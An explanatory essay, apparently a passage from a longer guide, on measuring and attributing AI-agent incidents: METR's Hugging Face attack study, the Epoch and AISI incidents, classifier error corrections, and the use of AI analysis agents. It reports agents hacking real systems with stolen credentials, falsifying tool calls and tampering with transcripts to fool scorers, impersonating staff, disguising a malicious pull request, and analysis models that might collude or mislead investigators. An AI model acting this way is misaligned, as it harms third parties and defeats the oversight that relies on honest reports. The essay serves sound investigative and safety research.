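In other cases, it is unclear how much a person was behind what an agent did. Moltbook, a social network that opened in early 2026, was meant to carry posts by AI agents while humans looked on, and researchers later studied how much of the activity was human-driven. "An agent posted this" can mean that the agent came up with the post unprompted, that its owner had given it a personality that made such a post almost certain, that the owner told it what to write, or that a person posted through its account. The post looks the same in every case. Timing can help a little, because an agent that wakes on a schedule tends to post at regular intervals, and a person who keeps prompting it disturbs that pattern. But an agent with a heavily scripted personality would also post on schedule. The instructions each agent received would settle the question,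 but generally only its owner has them, so a reader of Moltbook can only guess where an idea came from. METR had the equivalent for July.

Anthropic's November 2025 report on a group it called GTG-1002 raises the same question about a crime. AI Era's *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, a page on an anonymous wiki, describes the case as a China-linked group using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run reconnaissance and intrusions against about 30 targets. Critics complained that Anthropic had given outsiders too little to verify. Without technical traces, such as the network addresses and file fingerprints involved, readers have only the company's description. Security companies often publish these traces when they report an intrusion, so that other organisations can search their own logs for the same attacker.

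The complaint affects some of the report's claims more than others, but it does not show that the report was wrong. Anthropic runs the service and could see what users typed and what the model produced, so it is a strong source on whether someone used Claude. It was less well placed to see who was at the keyboard, what people did between prompts, or what happened on the victims' machines, and the claim of a largely AI-run operation depends on those points. The wiki page adds no evidence on any of them. It repeats Anthropic's account and presents it as an established precedent, and a reader who found several such summaries might think the case had several sources. Records from even one victim would have helped more in checking the account, as Hugging Face's did in July.

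In the Epoch AI incident of October 2026, the people involved agreed on almost everything except which model was involved. On 20 October about 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, for administrator credentials and confidential results, according to AndreyEx, a Russian-language site that retells the published accounts. The agents belonged to Trajectory Labs, a company that was studying how agents respond to an unsolvable task. Trajectory found the activity in its own logs and told Epoch the next morning. Trajectory said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch said it could not independently confirm which models had taken part.

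Epoch's other evidence could not identify the model. In three hours, Epoch logged 487 messages to a hotline it had set up for agents to write to its staff, and 36,411 requests to a decoy address on its site. A web request looks the same whichever model composed it, and the agents' own statements were no help because some agents claimed to be Epoch employees, engineers or auditors. Two sources therefore report the event, but only one of them names the model as Gemini 4 Argon.

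Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Trajectory named the wrong model, but it could have made an innocent mistake, for instance if some runs used a different version or a fallback model. Trajectory could release its records of calls to Google's service, which should name the model that answered each one, and Google could compare them with its own. Epoch could defend its website without knowing which model the agents ran on, but anyone who cites the incident as evidence about Gemini 4 Argon needs to know. Until Trajectory or Google publishes such records, the careful wording is that the agents ran on that model according to Trajectory Labs.

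## Counting how often something happened

Once investigators know which agents acted, they can ask how common the behaviour was. METR's best-known figure is the roughly 700 agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. This is a count, and the corresponding rate ranges from about 1% to over 90%, depending on which larger group of agents the 700 are divided by.

### What the 700 agents are a share of

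| Question | Took part | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many of the agents that used the message board joined the attack? | about 700 | about 1,200 | 58% |
| How many joined, of those active on the board for at least four hours before it began? | at least 480 | 533 | over 90% |
| How many joined, of all the agents OpenAI launched? | about 700 | 20,000 or 50,000 (assumed) | 3.5% or 1.4% |
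| How many joined, of the agents with a task no model has ever solved? | about 700 | 4,400 or 11,000 (assumed) | 16% or 6% |

The bottom two rows are illustrative, because METR gives the number of agents launched only as "tens of thousands". The last row also assumes that OpenAI spread its agents evenly over the 898 tasks and that every attacker had one of the 198 that no model has solved.

The figure of over 90% measures how readily agents follow each other once they are in contact. Measuring how often a run of ExploitGym ends in an attack on another company means dividing by the number of agents launched, which lowers the rate to a few per cent. Someone who thinks the broken tasks were to blame would need the last row, which OpenAI could fill in properly from its own records.

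The gap between 58% and 90% is not enough to show that agents were reluctant to attack. If about 480 of the attackers came from the group of 533, the other 220 or so came from the remaining 670 agents on the board, which is only a third of them. But some of the early agents had small budgets and finished on 9 July, two days before the attack began. METR also found that agents who arrived during the attack joined in very quickly. It did not publish how many agents were running during the attack, knew about it and stayed out, which readers would need to know to assess restraint.

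METR searched about 1,300 transcripts, so dividing 700 by 20,000 gives the right rate for all launched agents only if no agent outside that set misbehaved. That is a fairly safe assumption for the attack on Hugging Face, because nearly all the board messages METR traced came from agents in the set. It would be a bad assumption for cheating in general, because an agent could cheat alone.

A percentage also depends on the unit counted and the period covered. On the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack. When METR kept only the messages that its classifier had rated as highly important, the share was about 90%. Neither figure shows how many agents were involved, because a few very active agents can produce much of the traffic. The leading coordinator sent about 10% of all work assignments over the time it was active, but closer to 20% on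 9 July and about 5% by 11 July. Quoting only the 20% would exaggerate its overall role.

Even the number of messages depends on what counts as one. The copy of the board has 1.2 million entries, but 87% of them are fragments of 5,855 files that agents had cut up to fit. METR's headline figure of "over 70,000 messages and files" counts each file once. A third dataset, which METR built from what agents read and wrote in their transcripts, has about 110,000 messages, partly because it includes posts that failed to go through. METR's figure of 63,363 messages for the week of the attack is the sum of three content categories (information, questions and results), although METR describes it as covering all of them. It leaves out 6,925 automated logs and coordination messages. The error is harmless here, but readers can only find errors like this by adding up the columns.

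### Where the definition draws the line

The 700 also depends on what METR meant by taking part. The number comes from a classifier sweep, in which a model checks every log against the same question. METR's question covered attacks on Hugging Face's infrastructure and anything clearly instrumental to them, such as looking online for exposed Hugging Face credentials. An agent that searched for a password and gave up could count the same as one that took over a server. METR also says that some agents may have participated only briefly. It is fair to say that about 700 agents took part in the attack, but not that they all broke into Hugging Face. There is no published count of the agents that got in.

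The measured rate of transcript tampering depends heavily on the definition. METR's final sweep found that at least 20% of agents had expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, though its classifier seems to have applied this criterion narrowly. Some earlier estimates were around 50%, using laxer criteria that also included other ways of tampering with the scorer. In a set of 1,300 agents, that is a difference of nearly 400. Part of the gap may come from the sample, because METR had a smaller and differently chosen set of transcripts at the time and does not specify which ones the earlier estimates covered. About 7% of transcripts contain clear evidence of a falsified tool call. As far as METR could tell, none of these falsifications hid anything important from it.

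Reports can describe all of these figures as the share of agents that "tampered with their logs", but only the 7% fits that description. The 20% and the 50% refer to what agents considered or wanted. An agent that writes "could we edit the log?" and then moves on has not tampered with it.

Counts are also easy to misread when a classifier can give several answers for the same agent. METR had analysis agents tag the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of the 100, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The counts for the seven tags add up to 367, so agents had between three and four tags on average. When METR had a model pick one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. It would be wrong to write that "97% did it to learn about the scorer", because that was at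 most a side interest for more than a third of those agents.

An investigator can avoid some of this by writing down the definition, with a few borderline examples, before running the sweep. Publishing both a strict count and a loose one, as METR did in a footnote, also helps readers see how much the count depends on the definition's wording.

### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

Model classifiers make errors (the reasons belong with the wider problems of using AI to read logs), and these errors bias the count in a way that simple arithmetic can partly undo. The sensitivity of a classifier is the share of true cases it catches. Its specificity is the share of non-cases it correctly passes over. If the true rate is θ, the share of logs that the classifier flags will on average be

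observed rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

The first term is the real cases it catches and the other is its false alarms. Solving for θ gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for language models that grade or classify text.

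METR found falsified tool calls in 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7.4%. It did not publish the sweep's sensitivity or specificity, so the error rates below are assumptions chosen to illustrate the formula.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected rate | Real cases | False alarms among the 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 10.5% | 137 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.99 | 9.3% | 120 | 12 |
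| 0.70 | 0.95 | 3.7% | 48 | 63 |

A drop of four points in specificity cuts the estimated rate by more than half, because clean transcripts far outnumber the others and a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. The data do limit how low the specificity can plausibly be. At 0.92, the classifier would flag about 104 transcripts even if no agent had tampered. That is more than the 96 METR found, so the formula returns a negative rate. A negative rate means that the assumed error rates are wrong or the sample is too small.

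For METR's count, the top two rows are more plausible than the bottom one. The 96 cases remained after follow-up analysis of the sweep's hits, which should have removed most of the false alarms. The cases that METR knew its sweep had missed, including a test by the agent that founded the message board, also suggest that the true count is higher. The 3.7% better shows what can happen when someone publishes a classifier's raw output without that follow-up.

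Investigators can measure the error rates by having people label a sample of logs and comparing their labels with the model's. The measured rates are then uncertain too. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for this. Suppose METR had checked its classifier on 50 transcripts known to contain tampering and 200 known to be clean, and it had caught 35 of the 50 and passed 198 of the 200. The paper's formula would give a 95% interval of about 6% to 13% for the true rate. An interval that ignored the classifier's errors would be about 6% to 9%, but it would look more precise only because it left out a source of uncertainty.

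In one example from Lee and colleagues' paper, with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and 30% of items flagged, it takes about 200 hand-labelled items to get an interval less than ten points wide. They suggest starting with a pilot of about ten items of each kind, then putting the remaining labels where they would shrink the interval most. For a rare behaviour, this often means labelling many clean logs, which is dull and easy to skip.

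*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that researchers routinely present raw scores from model judges with no correction and no interval. The paper also gives a reason to be careful with the correction. The divisor in the formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is close to zero for a weak classifier, so the formula magnifies any mistake in the error rates.

A classifier whose error rates differ between models can create false differences between them. Suppose two models each misbehave in 10% of runs, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.70 for both. Its specificity is 0.95 on the first model's transcripts but 0.90 on the second's, perhaps because the second model's writing style looks suspicious. The classifier will flag 11.5% of the first model's runs and 16% of the second's. If the investigators measured specificity only on the first model and applied it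 to both, the corrected rates would be 10% and 16.9%. The correction would widen the false gap from 4.5 points to 6.9. Comparing the research model with GPT-5.6 Sol in the July transcripts would therefore require separate error rates for each.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, is another way to combine a few careful hand labels with many cheap model labels. The investigator calculates the model's rate over the whole set, then uses a random hand-labelled sample to find how far the model is off on average, and adds the difference:

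estimate = model's rate on all logs + average of (hand label − model label) on the sample

Suppose researchers read 200 of the 1,300 transcripts, chosen at random. The model had flagged 15 of these, two of them wrongly, and the researchers find six real cases it missed, for a total of 19. The model's rate on the sample is therefore 7.5%, two points below the true rate of 9.5%. Adding two points to the model's 7.4% on the full set gives 9.4%, with a margin of roughly three points either way. The 200 hand labels alone would give 9.5%, with a margin of about four points. The combined estimate has a narrower margin because the model is right most of the time, and a model that was often wrong would narrow it very little.

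The sample has to be random, or at least resemble the full set. If the 200 came from the transcripts that OpenAI had picked for signs of the break-in, tampering might be more common among them than in the full set. The average error would then differ too, which would make the estimate wrong. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can be biased in this situation, while the older correction is not. That advantage depends on the classifier having the same sensitivity and specificity in both sets, which would not be the case if, say, the hand-picked transcripts contained the most blatant tampering.

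Both methods assume the human label is correct. This is optimistic for the July transcripts, because METR's staff often struggled to interpret a passage. The transcripts were also too long for anyone to realistically read 200 of them in six days. A team in that position could label short stretches of transcript instead, as long as it then reports a rate per stretch.

### When the behaviour is rare

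Even a good classifier can badly miscount rare behaviours, which are often the ones people care about most. Suppose 100 logs out of a million contain the behaviour, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.999. It will correctly flag 90 of the 100, but it will also wrongly flag one in a thousand of the other 999,900, which is about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 8% of the 1,090 flags are correct, and the raw count is about eleven times the true number.

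The correction formula is little help here because it gives the right answer only when specificity is known almost exactly. If the true specificity is 0.999 and the investigators estimate it at 0.9989, the corrected rate falls below zero. They would need hundreds of thousands of hand-labelled logs to measure specificity that precisely.

The practical solution is to read the flagged logs and count the confirmed cases. A small team can read 1,090 logs if they are short. A second classifier can first reduce the number to read. If it has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99 on the flagged logs, it will leave 81 real cases and about ten false alarms. This works only if the two classifiers make different mistakes, and running the same model twice with a reworded question may not make the mistakes different enough.

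Reading the flagged logs won't reveal the ten cases that the classifier missed. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged logs would have about a 1% chance of containing one. It is more useful to test the classifier on cases that the investigators already know about from other sources, as METR could with its tampering sweep.

One of the two real examples of false alarms in METR's report comes from a sweep for agents that considered alerting a human to the hacking or cheating. The sweep produced ten hits, and METR judged that between three and six were genuine. If each hit came from a different transcript, the classifier wrongly flagged at most seven of 1,300 transcripts. That is a specificity above 99%, yet roughly half of its hits were false. METR was right to report the checked number, because the raw count would have made agents seem to consider alerting a human up to about three times as often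 as they did.

The other example concerns "trip-wires", scripts that agents set up to send a message to the board when the scorer touched a certain file. METR counted these messages by searching for typical wording and got 351 matches. But agents often set off their own trip-wires by accident, which sends the same message, so METR says in its appendix that it expects most of the matches to be false positives. Its table of message types gives the 351 without that warning, so a reader who relied on the table alone would probably overestimate how often the scorer set off a trip-wire.

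False alarms are more likely in long transcripts. METR ran its sweeps on one context window (the text a model can take in at once) at a time, and a long transcript has many windows. If a classifier has a specificity of 0.99 per window and its errors are independent, a clean transcript of 20 windows has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. The classifier also has more chances to catch a real case. An error rate measured on single windows therefore does not apply to whole transcripts, and a report should make clear whether it counted windows or transcripts.

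### Small samples and linked runs

Sometimes investigators check only a sample, because the question is too laborious to put to every log. METR took 30 agents' transcripts at random and found that nine of those agents had received assignments that went back, directly or through others, to the leading coordinator. That is 30%, but another draw of 30 could easily have given six or twelve. The usual way to express this is a 95% interval, calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95 out of 100 such samples. Wilson's formula works well for small samples. For a share p in a sample of n, with z = 1.96, it is

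(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For nine out of 30, this gives a range of 17% to 48%, or about 220 to 620 of the 1,300 agents. The sample shows that the coordinator's influence went well beyond a few close collaborators, but not whether it reached a fifth of the agents or nearly half.

A count of zero is also uncertain when the sample is small. During its first visit, METR often ran classifiers over only 10 to 30 transcripts. One such check found no agent that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. When a behaviour does not occur in n independent cases, its true rate could be as high as about 3/n, so zero out of 30 is compatible with a rate of up to 10%, and zero out of ten with a rate of more than 25%. The finding may well be right, and the many quotations in which agents call the attack out of scope support it, but the sample alone would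 allow dozens of exceptions among the 1,300.

These formulas assume that each case is independent, and in July that was plainly untrue. Putting 480 out of 533 into Wilson's formula gives a neat interval of 87% to 92% for the share of agents that join an attack. But the agents were reading the same board, nearly all ran on one model, and they watched each other join. If OpenAI could repeat the week from the start, one early message might turn the group elsewhere and the rate might be close to zero. As evidence about what such groups of agents tend to do, the whole episode is nearer to one observation than to 533. (As a plain description of that week it needs no sampling interval, because METR examined nearly all the agents concerned.)

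### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had an incident two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face and published its account in August. Its agents were working on a hacking challenge in a cyber range, a simulated computer network, and AISI had deliberately given them access to the open internet. Some of them acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code.

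AISI's *Incident Report* gives the denominator missing from the July accounts. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found unsanctioned action on the live internet in ten runs, or 8% (95% interval about 4% to 14%). It reviewed all the runs by automated scanning and expert reading, so the total includes runs in which nothing happened. AISI did not publish an error rate for the scanning, but 122 runs are few enough for experts to check a good part of the work.

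The 8% is an average over very different models. AISI used Anthropic's Mythos 5 in 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 35. Only one of the ten runs involved Sol, so the other nine must have been Mythos runs.

| Model | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

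If AISI had used Mythos 5 for every run, the overall rate might have been about 21%, and without Mythos 5 it would have been about 1%. The 8% applies only to this batch of tests, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the rate at which AI agents do such things.

AISI also counted 19 actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by Sol. Several actions can come from the same run, so dividing 19 by the 122 runs, which gives 16%, does not give the share of runs with such an action. AISI warns that the 19 were not separate incidents and traces most of them to a single sustained line of activity by one agent.

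The ten runs were not fully independent either. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts and files. Later agents found and used this material. If such links meant the 122 runs held only as much information as 61 independent ones, the interval for the 8% would widen to about 4% to 18%. The comparison between models would be weakened more, because some of the nine Mythos runs may have resulted from an earlier one.

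People disagree about what caused the behaviour. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. AISI thinks this contributed, but notes that agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. Its post says only that "a number" of runs were misconfigured. If it gave the rate of misbehaviour in runs with and without the mistake, readers could see how much the mistake mattered.

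The July attack on Hugging Face involved 700 agents, compared with ten runs in AISI's incident, but it was a smaller share of everything launched: roughly 1.4% to 3.5%, against AISI's 8%. The comparison is rough because AISI counted any unsanctioned action on the live internet, while METR counted only agents involved in one attack. Nobody has published a search of the tens of thousands of July runs that never touched the board.

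## Delegating the reading to AI tools

Most of METR's counts depend on a model having read the transcripts, because the three investigators could not have read them all themselves. If the average transcript was three million tokens long, they contained about 3.9 billion tokens in total, and someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need nearly a century to finish. Reading the 63,000 or so board messages at ten seconds each would take about 175 hours, and ten seconds is seldom enough to understand one. By the third visit, OpenAI was letting METR send up to 400 million tokens a minute to its models. At that rate, reading every transcript once would take about ten minutes, assuming the same average length.

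METR gave the work to analysis agents, which are AI agents that investigators use to search, classify or summarise logs. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and many managed nested groups of sub-agents that each read part of the material. METR estimates that the analysis used about $400,000 of OpenAI model credits, which OpenAI provided free. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Reading a thousand pages at two minutes a page takes about 33 hours, so the investigators could not study all of the analysis carefully either.

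METR says that without AI, a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available, but it lists its dependence on these agents among the main limitations of its findings. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote on X that he had semi-jokingly called the effort a "slop-vestigation".

### From a question to a finding

METR's search for deception had several steps, and each could go wrong. The investigators first had to turn a broad interest in deception into questions that a model could answer about a piece of text, and they settled on separate questions about deceiving humans, evading security checks and tampering with transcripts. An agent that falsifies a tool call to fool an automatic scorer has not tried to deceive a human, so even an accurate classifier should pass over it in a sweep limited to deceiving humans.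 METR added the question about tampering only on its last visit, after follow-up work on an earlier sweep had uncovered such falsified calls.

For each question, Sol searched the transcripts one context window at a time and listed the entries that seemed most relevant or interesting. An agent may plan something in one window and do it in another, and a model given only the second may find nothing odd. Searches also miss things they should be able to find. METR's sweep for communication outside the main message board missed a channel in which agents wrote to each other in the property fields of stored files. A separate sweep for attempts to delete or change messages found it.

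Sol also classified the entries, giving each a subcategory where one applied and a rating from 1 to 5 for how important or interesting it was. Entries with low ratings were less likely to reach a person. An analysis agent drew up 56 categories of work for the messages on the board, and another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, assigned the messages to them. Terra seemed very unreliable at distinguishing attempts to tamper with transcripts from attempts to trick the scorer directly, so METR merged the two groups in its charts. METR classified the messages at the last minute and had no chance to check what surrounding text Terra had received with each one.

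After each sweep, an analysis agent read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, sometimes sent sub-agents to read whole transcripts and answer questions, and wrote up its conclusions. The agent above a sub-agent may see only its answer, not the transcript, so if the answer omits an important qualification, the final summary will probably omit it too. Greenblatt thinks models may have trouble getting informative analysis from their sub-agents, and he notes that any one agent could read only a tiny fraction of the data.

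The investigators then read mostly excerpts that the analysis agents had chosen, though they also read many board messages and some random stretches of transcript. A reader can check whether a chosen excerpt supports the claim beside it, but can't tell from the excerpt whether the agent left out evidence against that claim.

Some of the results got very little human attention. METR ran twelve sweeps over the full set of transcripts, but it had no time to read and use much of the analysis from three of them, and it read a fourth quickly. One of the three was the sweep for evading security checks, so METR took its examples from an earlier version that covered about 285 transcripts. METR says that agents frequently reasoned about evading such checks. The examples show that agents reasoned this way, but "frequently" comes from Sol's own write-up, and METR gives no count to support it.

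### Errors that METR found

A figure in one early draft was wrong because an analysis agent had missed a large amount of the data, and the investigators took some time to notice. Another agent reported several made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. METR also asked an agent to search all the transcripts for anything interesting. Many of its claims did not hold up, but it found some real examples of conflict between agents.

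A person can catch the first of these errors without reading any transcripts, by adding up the numbers in the figure and comparing the total with the number of records. That check would not catch the invented differences, so someone has to ask the agent for examples of each difference and look for them in both sets. Errors in code are even harder to catch. Analysis agents wrote most of the text patterns that sorted board messages into types, and METR is not fully confident that the details of the code match what it had asked for.

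METR's first worry is that other errors of this kind remain in its report. We can't estimate how many from the known errors, since those are only the ones somebody noticed. According to Greenblatt, the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details. METR got somewhat better results by changing its prompts, but it still believes a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

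Greenblatt also says the team properly understood many parts of the story only on the final day of its last visit. This delay was partly because most of the transcripts arrived late, so it does not measure how badly the analysis agents performed.

### The malicious pull request

During the attack, one agent used stolen credentials to open a malicious pull request (a proposed code change that a repository's owners can accept or reject) in a private Hugging Face repository. It labelled the change "isolated diagnostics" and described the request as "Temporary CI network diagnostics; do not merge". CI, or continuous integration, is the automatic building and testing of new code, so a Hugging Face engineer who came across the request could easily have mistaken it for a colleague's routine test.

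METR considers this one of the strongest known examples of an agent trying to avoid detection by people. But the analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR then had a second analysis agent review it. The second agent said the first might have overstated how concerning the behaviour was, because the agent under investigation had got approval from the message board and, as far as it knew, might have had approval from the repository's owner.

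Neither argument is convincing. The board consisted of other agents, which had no authority over Hugging Face's code. An agent using stolen credentials also has little reason to assume the owner has agreed. The second analysis agent seems to have accepted the attackers' idea of who could give permission.

METR did not see either analysis agent say anything plainly false, and has no specific evidence that they played the episode down on purpose. The first summary was misleading because of what it did not spell out, so checking it against the transcript sentence by sentence might have turned up no errors. A reader could notice the problem only by looking at the pull request itself and at how the agent had got its access.

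METR's second worry comes from its finding that Sol frequently and uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR fears that its anecdotes may therefore be too charitable about deception, but also that they may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. The agents on the board were often very excited about their own work, so a summary that adopts their viewpoint could well do both. People who call the July agents "rogue" and people who think the story is overblown both have reason to be wary of the summaries.

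A charitable reading can also be correct. In another transcript, an agent considered a method that would be "less suspicious". An analysis agent argued that the word referred to a filter that rejected malicious-looking content, so the first agent was not trying to fool a person. This is plausible because most of the reasoning about detection that METR found concerned automatic checks. METR included the argument in a footnote to the quotation so that readers could weigh it.

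### Whether the analysis agents could have been deceptive

METR's third worry is that Sol may have misled it deliberately. Some of the agents in the attack had run on Sol and had cooperated with other agents in activity they recognised as unwanted and outside their task. METR thought reading transcripts full of such cooperation might make an analysis agent more inclined to collude. It noticed no lies, but is not confident that it would have noticed them. Greenblatt writes that the team had no strong reason to believe its models would try to undermine the investigation, but METR's point is that its methods would not have protected it if deception had occurred.

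METR's findings that something rarely or never happened depend on Sol's honesty much more than some of its other findings do. Hugging Face has its own records of the break-in, and anyone with access can open one of the 96 transcripts with falsified tool calls and look at the output. But when METR reports that agents only rarely reasoned about evading detection by humans, it relies on Sol having flagged the cases that exist, because people hardly ever read the passages that a model passes over. If Sol had missed or hidden a few much worse cases, the published account would look the same, and METR says that its scans cannot rule such cases out. OpenAI's researchers told METR that their monitoring systems designed to find severe deception had found nothing notable so far, which is some reassurance, though it comes from the company under investigation.

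A model from another developer would have been a useful check here, but METR describes using only OpenAI's models for its analysis.

Greenblatt thinks that incidents are getting harder to understand more quickly than AI is getting better at helping people understand them. He has good reason to expect harder cases, because the July agents reasoned and communicated in natural language, were generally not much more capable than humans, and were fewer than he expects in future incidents. But his claim about which trend is faster is an impression from one investigation, carried out under severe time pressure.

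### Hugging Face and GLM 5.2

Sol's filters against hacking interfered with METR's analysis at first. OpenAI then gave METR a version of the model without the filters, which METR calls crucial. Investigators who lack the developer's help cannot count on getting such a version.

Hugging Face had met the same obstacle two weeks earlier. Analysing its logs with a model meant submitting large amounts of real attack code. Safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) referred to one unnamed model from a leading US company. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, names Claude Opus and Fable, but Hugging Face's disclosure does not name any models, so the names need confirmation.

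Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. GLM-driven agents reconstructed the timeline, identified the credentials the attackers had touched, extracted technical traces that could help detect the same attackers elsewhere, and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran locally, the analysis didn't send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company's systems.

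Hugging Face's disclosure gives no error rate for this analysis and does not describe how staff checked it. The later timeline is easier to check because it matches METR's data where the two overlap and, according to the security company HiddenLayer, draws on both Hugging Face's own logs and logs recovered from the attackers' base. There is no such check on the attackers' motive, and Hugging Face is appropriately cautious about it, introducing its account with "As far as we were able to infer" in the passage that Schneier quotes.

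The Decoder's *Hugging Face says an AI agent hacked its infrastructure* points out that Hugging Face has a business interest in presenting open models as indispensable for security work. That is a reason to be cautious about the company's general advice, but METR's experience with Sol suggests that the problem with safeguards is real. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* sensibly advises anyone who plans to use a commercial model in an investigation to test it on real malicious material beforehand and keep a local model available.

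A model that accepts such material can also help attackers. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM 5.2's safeguards allow it to help agents develop exploits. CAISI also found that the model may resist hijacking better than the other Chinese open models it had evaluated. An agent is hijacked when it acts on text in its data as if that text were an instruction. This is a real risk in an investigation because attack logs are full of commands, and the July message board was full of requests to other agents. It is safer to run analysis agents without internet access, on a read-only copy of the logs.

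### How much AI analysts disagree

Two studies from 2026 measured how much AI analysts differ when they work on the same data. Both used statistical datasets, which are much tidier than transcripts, but unlike METR, they had enough repeated runs to see what changed the answer.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave each AI analyst a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. One of the three datasets concerns whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Of the 29 human teams that had earlier studied this question, 20 found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. The researchers did 4,946 runs, using four models and five versions of the instructions. One version was neutral, one described the hypothesis as plausible and one described it as implausible. The other two asked the analyst to look for support,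 and one of these openly encouraged p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one supports the hypothesis.

With the strongest encouragement, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, than when the instructions called the hypothesis implausible. Calling it plausible rather than implausible made a much smaller difference. So a hint about what the investigator expects may do limited harm, but an instruction to find supporting evidence can change the conclusion. A classifier sweep that asks for the best examples of deception is closer to such an instruction. It is fine for finding candidates, but they should then be assessed using a separate, neutral request. Bertran and colleagues also cite a working paper by Asher and colleagues, *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, as evidence that models can adjust an analysis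 to suit what the researcher seems to want.

An AI auditor using Claude Sonnet 4.5 then read the full transcript of every run and passed 3,303 of them (67%). It rejected 21% to 23% of the runs with the three milder instructions, and 53% and 57% of the runs with the other two. Excluding the rejected runs reduced the effect of the instructions but did not eliminate it. An AI reviewer can therefore remove many bad analyses, but those it approves may still lean in the direction the request encouraged.

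The auditor's decisions also show how hard it is to detect a model favouring its own work. It rejected 18% of the runs by Sonnet 4.5, the model the auditor itself ran on, and between 26% and 48% of the runs by the other three models. Sonnet may have been the best analyst. The auditor also wasn't always lenient towards Sonnet. With the strongest encouragement, it rejected 48% of Sonnet's runs and only 32% of those by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Telling quality from favouritism would require human ratings of the same runs, and Bertran and colleagues call the evaluation of such auditors an open question. In a 2024 experiment with news summaries, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models which were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. This is a reason to worry about Sol judging its own transcripts, though the models they tested are now very old.

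Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 agents test six hypotheses about a stock market fund, using ten years of trading data. The agents ran on two Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours, whereas the human study it was modelled on took about 27 years of combined working time.

The agents' estimates of how fast trading volume had grown varied widely, with the middle half spanning 10.7 percentage points a year. Nearly all of this spread came from whether agents measured volume in dollars or in shares, both of which are reasonable. Among agents that made the same choice, the spread was at most a quarter of a point. Each of the two models also consistently tended to use particular measures. METR's estimates of interest in tampering probably differed for a similar reason. Two analysis agents may therefore disagree only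 because they counted different things, and investigators can check this by asking each for its definition.

Agreement between agents can also be misleading. The spread hardly changed when the agents revised their work after receiving written reviews from other AI agents. It shrank a great deal when they saw the five top-rated reports, mostly because they imitated those reports. In trial runs without proper isolation, agents found and copied each other's output. If ten analysis agents read the same summary and then reach the same conclusion about a transcript, their agreement is closer to one independent opinion than to ten.

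Gao and Xiao then designed a stricter process for checking published research. One agent lists the defensible ways to do the analysis, a second rejects the invalid ones before there are any results, a third runs the rest, and a fourth reviews the work and can block it. They report that this cross-examination found the substantive errors before the human review did. AI review can therefore be useful, at least when the reviewer has a fixed standard and the power to stop the work. METR's second analysis agent, which was asked to recheck the pull request, may have lacked both the standard and the power.

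Studies of agent logs suggest that models are better at identifying roughly what went wrong than at locating it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang et al., 2025) tested models on failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right in 53.5% of cases, but no method found the decisive step in more than about one case in seven. Today's models are far stronger, so these figures are not a good estimate of Sol's accuracy. But they show why it helps to score an analysis agent separately on identifying what happened and on locating it in the log.

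### Tools for searching transcripts

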